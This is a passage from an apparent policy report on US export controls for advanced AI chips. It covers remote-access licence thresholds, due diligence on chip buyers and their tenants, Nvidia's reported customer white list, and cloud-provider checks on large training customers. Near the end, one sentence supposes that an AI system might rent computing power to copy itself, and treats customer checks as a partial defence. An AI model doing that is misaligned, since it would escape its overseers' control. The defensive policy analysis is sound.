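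At the H100's TPP of 15,832, the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. That is far less than the developers of frontier models use. TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below it, while 800 for a week would exceed it.

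An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them work as a single pool. For example, if an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the operator runs the sites as one pool, the total is 12.7 million and its chip supplier needs a licence. If the sites share no work or data, neither reaches the threshold.

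It is less clear whether tenants should be counted separately or together. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to access for "an entity" from a restricted country and in another to access for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if BIS counts them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious supplier will add the tenants together.

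The rule also covers tenants who work on behalf of others. A Dutch company with no Chinese owners might rent 2,000 H100s in Norway and train a model for a customer in Shenzhen. The chip supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know of the arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would apply the same reasoning to a tenant that merely provides models to a company from a restricted country. The supplier then has to know something about the clients of its customer's tenants, which is demanding for a company that sells servers.

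### Checking the data centre's own checks

Sellers could previously take a buyer's word until something looked wrong, but section 744.24 now requires them to get information about the KYC checks that a foreign data centre carries out on its own customers, and to be able to produce it. The information must cover whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. National Law Review adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of this.

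If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight goes further, saying the supplier is presumed to know of the forbidden use. The two accounts are compatible if the presumption applies to a supplier that leaves the red flag unresolved. A data centre that promised its tenants confidentiality will have to get their consent to disclosure or look for chips elsewhere.

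A supplier must ask who owns or controls a data centre's tenants, directly or indirectly, but needs a licence only if a tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. If a Chinese fund owns 30% of a tenant in Dubai and appoints two of its directors, the data centre should report this, but it doesn't clearly make the tenant Chinese. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, in which case the licence requirement could cover the Dubai tenant.

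A supplier that ships without a licence because none is necessary must also tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance. The recipient must apply for that licence before making the change. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that installed its chips for local banks needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company two years later. BIS can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence because the sale presents an unacceptable risk.

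Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after it took effect, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters much less to an operator that has all the hardware it wants than to one that plans to buy the next generation of chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant volume" for these existing arrangements, though the firm expects the 12 million TPP figure to apply.

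The rule contains one exclusion based on what the chips compute. No licence is needed if the restricted access is only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The definition leaves out any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and a company that relies on the exclusion must file information with BIS. The exclusion will probably matter a lot to China's large internet companies, which run recommenders on a huge scale. It also gives them a reason to describe other work as recommendation. A supplier can collect a written statement that a cluster only ranks videos, but the same chips could train a language model overnight with no visible change to the hardware.

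### An argument about the past

In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 headquarters test, which covered chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that these words always included chips that someone else bought on the entity's behalf, and chips in a data centre where such an entity was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves.

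The old and new tests thus cover different data centres. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and intends 600 of them for a Chinese company. Those 600 chips provide 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they are 60% of the operator's total, so the reinterpreted test of 2023 applies. If an operator with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, those chips are only 1% of its total, but they provide 15.8 million TPP, so the new test applies.

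Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the *Toaster* article treats them as a retroactive ban. These doubts are reasonable, because BIS had published the opposite advice about computing services in general and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale sees the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a decent defence against a charge of wilful violation, but it might still prefer to settle because BIS will decide its future licence applications.

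The rule's origins add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The Bureau, which has to interpret and enforce the rule, may therefore support it less than other agencies do.

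### Five more countries, and the Emirates

Sellers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if they find no Chinese parent company behind the buyer. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

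Buyers and end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, but the exporter must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but BIS will learn how many chips were sent and where.

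Law firms describe the position of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight includes it among the destinations with a new licence requirement. A&O Shearman writes that the requirement applies to the Emirates only as far as a separate rule of July 2026 imposes one, and BIS's summary of the November rule lists only the other five countries. The July rule explains most of the difference. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026), it moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, a group of favoured US partners, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips. The November rule exempts A:5 countries from the general requirement. That would have exempted the Emirates too, but by A&O Shearman's account the rule avoids this by naming them separately.

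The Emirates are therefore covered, but the requirement predates November. A seller needs no licence if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on an approved list. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) says the list includes government agencies but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The list also includes certain US AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two companies based in the Emirates, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

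The following table applies these rules to an order for Nvidia's B300, which is too powerful for the H200 policy.

| Buyer and site | Does the seller need a licence? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| German company, site in Germany, no restricted tenants | No | – |
| Malaysian company, site in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | No, if the exporter files monthly reports and knows of no forbidden use | – |
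| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Emirati company that is not on the approved list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| German company that will rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Case by case |

Under the rules as written, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting B300s in Germany than of owning them in Singapore. In practice it may not, because BIS can refuse every application it reviews "case by case."

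The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. This removed the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its special authorization for trusted data centres, and its control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone could copy and run elsewhere.

### How foundries vet chip designers

A restricted company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips might have a foundry make its own design, perhaps through a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and chip packagers to vet designers much as vendors vet buyers. Unless foundries and packagers can show otherwise, they must presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre accelerators in group 3A090.a, which need a licence for many customers.

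The original rule offered three ways to do so, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) summarized them in April. The designer could be approved by BIS, the packaging company could be approved, or the designer could qualify as "authorized" by meeting criteria in the regulations. Some of these depended on a manufacturer's attestation about the finished chip, such as its number of transistors. Such an attestation is better evidence than a vendor usually gets from a buyer, because the manufacturer can examine the chip.

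The November rule relies more on who designed the chip than on attestations about it. Designers in China or the five newly controlled countries, among others, generally have to be approved or authorized, as do those with an ultimate parent there. A foundry also needs a licence to transfer a 3A090.a chip made on an advanced process, whatever the destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule may therefore hold up an honest Israeli start-up while it applies for approval, which is one drawback of screening companies by where they are headquartered.

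### What the law leaves out

These rules concern foreign access to American technology. In explaining the November rule, BIS lists the dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Because of these concerns, a seller has to find out who owns the buyer, where the chips will be and whether a restricted company will use them, but not how safely the buyer develops its models.

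A buyer inside the United States faces even fewer questions, because a domestic sale is not an export. A well-funded laboratory that orders 50,000 accelerators for Texas needs no licence, and export law matters to its supplier mainly if the supplier has reason to think the chips will leave the country. The November rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers".

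BIS could perhaps attach safety conditions to some licences for foreign data centres, as it attached testing and KYC conditions to sales of the H200. It cannot do this for the laboratory in Texas, because the laboratory never has to apply for a licence.

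## Checking the buyer: ownership, contracts and site visits

Export law requires a seller to find out who owns a foreign buyer and who will use the chips, but mostly lets the seller decide which documents to ask for and how to check them. Suppose a two-year-old cloud company in Singapore wants 512 eight-chip servers for a data centre in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. A careful seller would start with checks it can make from a desk and leave the site visit until later.

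The seller should assume that anyone planning to divert the chips can afford to look respectable. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* gives the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips in October 2026 as about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China. Someone who bought 100 racks at the international price and resold them in China would take in about $220 million more than the racks cost. That would pay for a real office, lease and auditor, so the documents in a diverter's file may well be genuine.

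### From the company register to the bank account

The buyer sends a certificate of incorporation, a tax number, a registered address and a list of directors to establish its legal identity. The seller can order its own extract from Singapore's company register and telephone the company on a number it found independently. These checks catch people who pose as a company they don't work for, but they miss shell companies, which are properly registered and do no business. To detect a shell company, the seller has to look for employees, earlier customers and an office that the company doesn't share with hundreds of others. A young start-up may have little of this either, so a seller who doesn't find them has reason to ask more questions but not yet to refuse the sale.

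Checking ownership takes longer. The buyer supplies a chart of its shareholders up to the ultimate parent, with share registers and accounts for each company in between, because the need for a licence can depend on where that parent has its headquarters. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises data-centre businesses to screen beneficial owners as well. The seller can check each company's shareholders in the register of the country where it is incorporated, until it reaches a country where outsiders generally can't look them up, such as the British Virgin Islands. From there, the seller has to rely on the buyer's statements and documents.

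A false ownership chart often looks tidy, but other facts may suggest that the named owner is a nominee, who holds the shares for someone else. The seller may notice that the named owner could never have afforded the stake, that the shares changed hands a month before the application, or that the person who negotiates the price and makes the decisions doesn't appear on the chart.

The seller then compares the names of the company, its owners and its directors with US government lists. The main one for chips is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for US goods and seldom get one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes a round of additions that included companies in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS's reasons for that round included diverting goods to Russia and misleading officials who were checking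 how buyers used American goods.

Software can search these lists in seconds, but a diverter can evade them almost as easily by registering a new company. Names written in Chinese can be spelled several ways in Latin letters, so the seller should also compare addresses and directors. A search may find no match simply because the government hasn't acted yet. AFP's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that BIS added Megaspeed to the list only in November 2026.

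A buyer can also have a listed owner without being on the list itself. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended it until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). When the rule is in force, it covers a buyer with two listed shareholders holding 30% and 25%, because their stakes add up to 55%. A seller who searched only for the buyer's own name would miss those shareholders.

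The last check the seller can make from its desk is where the money comes from. An order of this size costs roughly $190 million at 2023 prices, which a two-year-old company is unlikely to have in the bank. It will need investors, a loan or advance payments from a tenant, and it can show the seller the agreements. The seller can ask the bank to confirm the loan directly and insist that payment come from an account in the buyer's name. If the deposit comes from a Hong Kong trading company that appears in none of the documents, the buyer is probably acting for someone else.

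A lender financing the purchase can help the seller screen the buyer, because its own money is at risk. Katten advises lenders to make export-control checks part of their loan decisions and to count more kinds of breach as a default. A bank that follows this advice will review much of the same material as the seller. A buyer who pays cash avoids this second check, which is one more reason for a seller to be wary of cash.

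### The end user and the building

The Singapore company will rent the chips out, so the seller also needs to see the company's contract with whoever will use them. Katten recommends that data centres require customers to state what they will use the computing for, including any model training, and prohibit use by, or resale to, companies from restricted countries. It also recommends reserving the right to audit the customer, suspend service and end the contract. These clauses give the data centre a remedy if the customer lied, but it still needs other evidence that the customer's statement is true.

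An interview with the tenant is better evidence. The seller can call through the tenant's own switchboard, so that the buyer can't have a friend pose as the tenant. Engineers who are about to rent 4,096 accelerators should be able to explain how they want the machines connected, what they currently run and when they need the new capacity. An impostor can memorize answers but will struggle with follow-up questions from someone who installs clusters for a living. Other warning signs are a rental price far from the market rate, or a tenant founded in the same month as the buyer. The seller should also ask about any capacity the contract doesn't cover. If the tenant has signed for only 500 chips, the buyer may honestly plan to rent out the other 3,596 by the hour, but the seller can't yet interview those customers.

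For the site, the buyer shows a lease, a power contract and a cooling design, and the seller sends someone to look. Each server needs up to 13.3 kilowatts, cooling and electrical losses included. If the visitor finds a power supply of 2 megawatts, the hall can run

2,000 kW ÷ 13.3 kW ≈ 150 servers,

and the buyer has to explain where the other 362 are going. It may have a second site or a power upgrade on the way, and the utility can confirm either. A buyer who keeps postponing the visit, or who shows a hall already full of another company's machines, is harder to believe.

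By visiting the site before delivery, the seller can confirm that the buyer has somewhere to put the servers. The buyer could move them later, so the seller needs other checks after delivery.

### The decision and the second application

A well-funded front company can pass any single check, but it will find it harder to keep its answers about the lease, the tenant and the loan consistent. If the lease doesn't begin until June but the tenant expects to start in January, the buyer needs to explain the discrepancy. Honest start-ups have discrepancies too, but they can usually produce emails that show how they arose.

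The seller can then approve the order, refuse it, ask for more evidence or put the facts to BIS. It can also approve a small first shipment and deliver the rest after an inspection. That limits the loss if the buyer is lying, but an honest buyer may be unable to start work with only a tenth of its cluster.

How soon a refused buyer can usefully reapply depends on why it was refused. It can supply a missing share register within a week and replace a doubtful tenant within a few months. To remove a large shareholder, it may need that shareholder's consent and someone to purchase the shares. The buyer can't fix the problem if the seller won't explain it, but a full explanation would also show a diverter which part of its story to improve. The seller could compromise by naming the failed step, such as ownership or funding, without revealing the evidence that led to the refusal.

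### Nvidia's white list

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had begun to check Asian buyers in much this way and had drawn up a "white list" of approved ones (relayed by Reuters in Nair, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*). The report said that Nvidia had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over the preceding months, with staff visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. More than half of its earlier customers, especially neoclouds, failed the initial review and lost their approval, though they could reapply after making changes.

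The reported change was mainly in how Nvidia checked its customers. According to Kommersant's *FT*, a Russian summary of the story, Nvidia had previously checked only whether customers complied with US export rules, but its staff now wanted to confirm that customers were really in business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* describes the aim as telling genuine businesses from shell companies set up to forward servers to China. Searching registers and lists is a poor way to tell them apart, which would explain why Nvidia began sending people to visit customers.

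All of this rests on three people whom the Financial Times did not name. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the many articles that repeated it add no independent confirmation. Nvidia had not commented publicly on the list when The Next Web published *Nvidia builds a white list*. Huang had made only a more general remark on the record, saying "We insist our partners are compliant" in May, after Taiwan had begun its own action against smuggling. His remark shows that Nvidia wanted to be seen as strict with the companies that sell its hardware, but it doesn't confirm that the list exists, how Nvidia compiled it or how many buyers it removed.

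The US government's role is uncertain for the same reason. The newspaper's sources said Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, with oversight and political backing from the Commerce Department. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters either. If the sources are right, the white list is partly a government measure, although no agency has issued it or has to defend it.

"More than half" is also less informative than it sounds, because it counts customers rather than chips. If most of the excluded neoclouds were small, Nvidia may have dropped a much smaller share of its sales than of its buyers. The Next Web notes that the Financial Times did not report how many companies remained on the list. A company can also fail a review without having diverted chips, for example because it couldn't document its shareholders in time.

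### How many honest buyers a check turns away

The results of screening depend heavily on how accurate the checks are. For example, suppose 200 companies apply to buy chips, and 20 of them would divert the chips to China. The checks catch 80% of the diverters but also wrongly refuse half of the 180 honest applicants. The seller then refuses 16 diverters and 90 honest companies, and approves 4 diverters and 90 honest companies. Diverters make up about 4% of approved customers, compared with 10% of applicants.

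The seller has stopped four out of five diverters, which it can fairly call a success, but 85% of the companies it refused had done nothing wrong. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption while keeping the others the same.

| Assumption | Diverters refused | Honest buyers refused | Diverters among approved buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 90 | 4 of 94 (4.3%) |
| 10 applicants would divert, not 20 | 8 | 95 | 2 of 97 (2.1%) |
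| 40 applicants would divert | 32 | 80 | 8 of 88 (9.1%) |
| Checks catch 95% of diverters | 19 | 90 | 1 of 91 (1.1%) |
| Checks catch 50% of diverters | 10 | 90 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Checks wrongly refuse 10% of honest buyers | 16 | 18 | 4 of 166 (2.4%) |

If the checks catch only half of the diverters and also refuse half of the honest applicants, diverters still make up 10% of approved buyers. The seller could nevertheless present the halving of its customers as a crackdown. Reducing the refusal rate for honest applicants to 10% would spare 72 honest companies without letting in more diverters. To do that, the seller needs better evidence about each buyer, which costs more than setting a stricter threshold.

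The example's 106 refusals out of 200 match the reported "more than half", but so would many other combinations of correct and mistaken refusals. All 106 buyers Nvidia refused might have been real diverters, for instance. Outsiders therefore can't judge the white list from the share of customers it removed. They would need to know what later happened to the approved buyers' chips, and whether the refused buyers had planned to divert chips.

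Counting companies rather than chips may also understate the remaining risk. Suppose each diverter orders 4,000 chips and each honest buyer 1,000. Without the checks, diverters would receive 80,000 of 260,000 chips, or 31%. With them, the four diverters who pass receive 16,000 of 106,000, or 15%, even though 96% of the approved buyers are honest. The checks reduce the number of diverted chips by 80%, but a seller would still do well to spend more on checking large orders than small ones.

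If all 106 refused companies use their right to reapply and face equally accurate checks, about 45 more honest companies and 3 more diverters get through. Diverters then make up about 5% of the approved list, which seems an acceptable trade-off for halving the number of wrongful refusals. This estimate assumes that diverters do no better at the second attempt. If they learn from the refusal and half of them pass, 8 more get in instead of 3, and diverters make up 12 of the 147 approved companies, or about 8%.

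### Who pays for a wrong refusal

While demand exceeds supply, a vendor loses very little by wrongly refusing a buyer, because another is waiting. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report that in November 2026 sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants.

As an invented example, suppose that during a chip shortage, refusing a buyer costs the vendor 1% of the order's value in delay. Selling to a diverter carries a one-in-four chance of a penalty of twice the order's value, an expected cost of 50%. A vendor that cares only about money should then refuse any buyer it thinks more than 2% likely to divert, since 2% of 50% is 1%. It would refuse even a company that is 97% likely to be honest. If chips were plentiful and each refusal cost the vendor a profit of 60%, the same penalty would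 never justify a refusal, though the threat of a trading ban would still make the vendor careful. Strict screening may therefore be due in large part to the shortage, and could weaken when it ends.

The refused buyer bears most of the cost, and small firms bear more of it in proportion to their size. Vetting takes lawyers, accountants and managers' time, and a small order doesn't reduce the work by much. If it costs $200,000, that is about 0.1% of the price of 512 servers but nearly 7% of the price of eight. For *New rules of AI chip access*, Singal (2026) interviewed analysts about the effect on India, and they expected something similar. Pareekh Jain of the consultancy EIIRTrend said Indian cloud providers would have to assign compliance and legal staff to Nvidia's checks and wait longer for their chips. Devroop Dhar of Primus Partners worried more about new and small AI companies on tight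 budgets, for which a delay matters most. Both men made these forecasts within days of the report, without offering measurements, and the checks reportedly did not target India.

Buyers can't easily prepare because Nvidia has not published what a company must do to get back on the list, as The Next Web points out. It adds that a lawful operator could lose its place over a shareholder it can't easily explain. The rules can also change while a buyer is trying to meet them. In the summer, Nvidia's sales staff told cloud providers, apparently not in writing, to do most of their business outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. By late November, Singh reports, chip sellers were warning neoclouds against having any Chinese customers, so a company that had cut its Chinese business to 40% over the autumn would still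 have fallen short.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published scoring system would help diverters pass the screening. But BIS publishes its red flags, and bank customers know they will have to prove their identity and explain where their money came from. Nvidia could publish which documents it asks for, how long a review takes and which kinds of ownership it won't accept, while keeping its detection methods secret.

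A buyer who thinks the refusal was a mistake can appeal only to the company that refused it. None of the accounts of the white list mentions an outside body that reviews the decisions. If BIS refuses a licence, the regulations provide for an appeal to the under secretary who heads the agency. The under secretary is not independent, but the agency has to decide under published rules. The Next Web objects that Nvidia keeps a private register at the request of a government that would rather not write one itself. This is a strong objection if the Commerce Department does oversee the list, because the government then influences who may buy without giving excluded buyers the procedure that follows a licence refusal. Letting buyers appeal to a retired judge or an outside auditor, who could see the evidence in confidence, would remedy this at little cost to a company of Nvidia's size.

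Refused buyers may also turn to Chinese chips, in which case the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to see how the buyers use their computing power. In the short run, there is good reason to doubt The Next Web's view that Nvidia's cuts hand business to Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that one technology executive told the Financial Times in July that all the Chinese suppliers had sold out, and a chipmaker that can't meet demand at home has few chips to spare for Malaysia. China's leading laboratories also still relied heavily on Nvidia in November to develop their main models, according to a Financial Times article that CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

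The argument will become stronger if Chinese factories catch up with demand. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that an analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects cloud providers in the region may buy from several vendors in future. Those vendors need not be Chinese, and Jain expects AMD and Intel to adopt checks like Nvidia's. If they do, a buyer refused by Nvidia would gain little by going to them.

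### Would the government be blunter?

A defender of strict vetting can argue that it leaves lawful buyers better off. If vendors let chips leak to China, the government will restrict whole countries, and honest companies there will lose their supply along with the companies that divert chips. A vendor, by contrast, can check one buyer's tenants and power contract and approve it even if the company next door is a front. On this view, the burden that vetting places on some honest companies preserves access for others.

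In November 2026, about four months after the report of the white list, BIS imposed its licence requirement on five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Nvidia had supposedly just checked its customers one by one. Nvidia then told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in the article that CNA carried. They did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

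The halt soon led some bankers to stop issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The government meant to restrict that kind of arrangement, but the halt may also have hurt companies it was not aimed at. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a data-centre business, fell 10.4% on 26 November while the wider market rose, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

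So buyers in those countries still faced the blunter control despite the white list. The list may have come too late, since the government was reacting partly to chips diverted from years of earlier sales. It may also have softened the control, since BIS reviews Malaysian applications case by case when it could have presumed denial. Outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia's checks made a difference without knowing what BIS considered.

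The defender has a stronger argument when criticising the government's rule as blunt. The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, but an independent Malaysian operator needs a licence however good its records are. The Business Times reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect data-centre demand in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. A vendor's review could at least approve a small Malaysian company on its own merits. In the invented example, an honest applicant had an even chance of getting its chips. During the halt, as the three people described it, a Malaysian buyer that had passed all of Nvidia's checks would have received no chips.

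## Checking who rents the chips from a cloud provider

A buyer can pass every check on its owners, its loan and its building, and a year later rent the chips to someone who would have failed. The seller may have interviewed the buyer's first cloud customer, but it has no part in choosing the next one. Renting also makes smuggling unnecessary, because an engineer in Shenzhen can run a job on servers in Johor. An inspector who counted those servers would find them all where the buyer said they would be.

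Stricter checks on buyers seem to have made renting more attractive. Chinese technology companies came to depend more on overseas clouds as fewer smuggled chips reached them, according to a Financial Times report cited by Oh Sang-yong in the Korean news service Newspim (2026).

Chip vendors are far removed from these tenants. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smuggling took place among "our customers' customers' customers", according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026). A tenant who rents through a reseller can be just as far removed from the vendor. The cloud provider is much closer, because it deals with its customers for as long as they use the chips.

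### What the provider can see

A cloud provider's bills record who pays, for which chips and for how many hours. The provider also knows how the chips are networked, because customers usually specify this when they order. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to BIS on possible cloud controls, examined how much a provider could infer from such records. Infrastructure as a service means renting out computers over the internet. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

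The bill gives a good idea of how much computing a tenant did. At its peak an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Heim and Egan assume that a training run achieves 40% of the peak. That is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million chip-hours,

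which 48,000 H100s would supply in 60 days. Heim and Egan put the cost at $350 million or more, at $5 an hour for each chip. A provider could hardly fail to notice such a customer.

The bill doesn't show how the tenant divided those hours. Developers run trials and start again, and Egan and Heim estimate in their earlier paper that total use can be two to four times that of the final training run. A tenant billed for 70 million chip-hours may have trained one model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, one model with half as many, or dozens of small models.

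Privacy promises and confidential computing make it hard for the provider to see a tenant's model, its training data or its intended use. The provider can ask the tenant to state a purpose and compare it with the amount and type of computing supplied. This comparison may not reveal a false statement, because a weather model and a chatbot could use the same amount and type of computing.

### Telling training from serving

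A provider has a better chance of telling whether a tenant is training a large model or serving a finished one to users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Osborne, Zilberman et al., 2024) argues that providers already hold most of the non-confidential information they need to identify the type of workload and how much compute it has used.

When thousands of chips train one model, each usually works on its own part of the job, and then they exchange results before the next step, so the cluster's activity follows a regular cycle. A company that serves a model runs many separate copies, each on a small group of chips that responds to its own users. Heim and Egan list several differences between training and serving that a provider could measure without reading the customer's data.

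| What the provider measures | Training one large model | Serving a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need fast links to one another | Thousands | A small group for each copy |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Little | A steady flow to many users' addresses |
| Activity over the day | Fairly constant, with irregular breakdowns | Lower when users are asleep |
| Activity across the cluster | Most chips do the same work at the same time | Each group follows its own users' requests |

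Providers also have diagnostic tools that show how an individual chip uses its memory and which kinds of small programs it runs. Heim and Egan point out that Amazon's cloud and other providers already detect customers who mine cryptocurrency in breach of their terms of service. They take this as evidence that a provider can recognise a type of work from outside, but not that existing tools would recognise AI training.

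These signs should work well for a very large customer that isn't trying to hide. It is hard to say how well they would work for one that is trying to hide, because Heim and Egan called their list early research and gave no error rates. Such a customer could send dummy traffic to invented users or slow its chips down at night, but it would have to pay for the wasted hours. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear, because in some newer training methods a model learns from answers it generates itself. At a few hundred chips, training is so common that the provider would learn very little about the risk by detecting it.

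### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run KYC checks on their largest AI customers. The scheme would apply to providers with enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. They left open whether it should also cover hardware suppliers and companies that train models on their own chips. If companies using their own chips were left out, nobody would check Google's own laboratory, even though Google would check outside laboratories that rent its chips. Egan and Heim thought the government would probably need new authority from the president to include these companies.

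They would set the threshold by total operations, starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, or its rival Claude 2. By one estimate GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would have affected only a handful of customers, all of which could afford the paperwork. The government would review the figure regularly. It could lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, or raise it if defences against misuse improved. In their December comment, Heim and Egan supported starting at 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden had just adopted in an executive order. They believed no existing model had been trained with that much compute.

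A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and send itself warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. In the 60-day run described above, the second warning would come on day 48, leaving 12 days to investigate. Egan and Heim expected providers to know about such large runs much earlier in practice, because nobody gets tens of thousands of chips without negotiating for them.

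The provider would record:

- the company's legal form, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of its beneficial owners and key staff
- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it
- later changes, such as a much larger order than the stated project needs, or signs of training by a customer who said it would only serve a model
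- each decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the cloud provider would report only customers who matched one. Egan and Heim suggest that these profiles cover companies on sanctions lists or the Entity List, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose funding is unclear. They would also cover anyone who asks for far more compute than the most advanced models currently use. That criterion concerns the size of the project, so it could apply to an American laboratory whose owners raise no concerns, even though a vendor or cloud provider would normally welcome its large order.

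An AI system might also try to rent computing power to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would offer some protection, although such a system might use an existing company.

A new unit in the Commerce Department could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and fine providers who deliberately broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks on customers and rewards for employees who report violations.

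### Why control rentals instead of sales?

Egan and Heim prefer screening cloud customers to limiting chip purchases because a provider can measure rented computing and shut it off. A Chinese company that buys 100 chips a month for five years ends up with a cluster of 6,000 that nobody outside can control, whereas one that rents 100 chips for five years never has more than 100 to use. A government can therefore permit small rentals without worrying that they will accumulate, and tighten the limit within days if the danger grows.

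Egan and Heim also wanted Chinese customers to keep using American clouds. They argued that the United States would keep the revenue and could see how much computing these customers used, whereas a ban would encourage them to build their own chips or rent elsewhere. They opposed a bill of July 2023 that would have barred support for the remote use of controlled chips by customers in China and Macau. They proposed requiring licences only for supplying computing above a threshold to companies on the Entity List.

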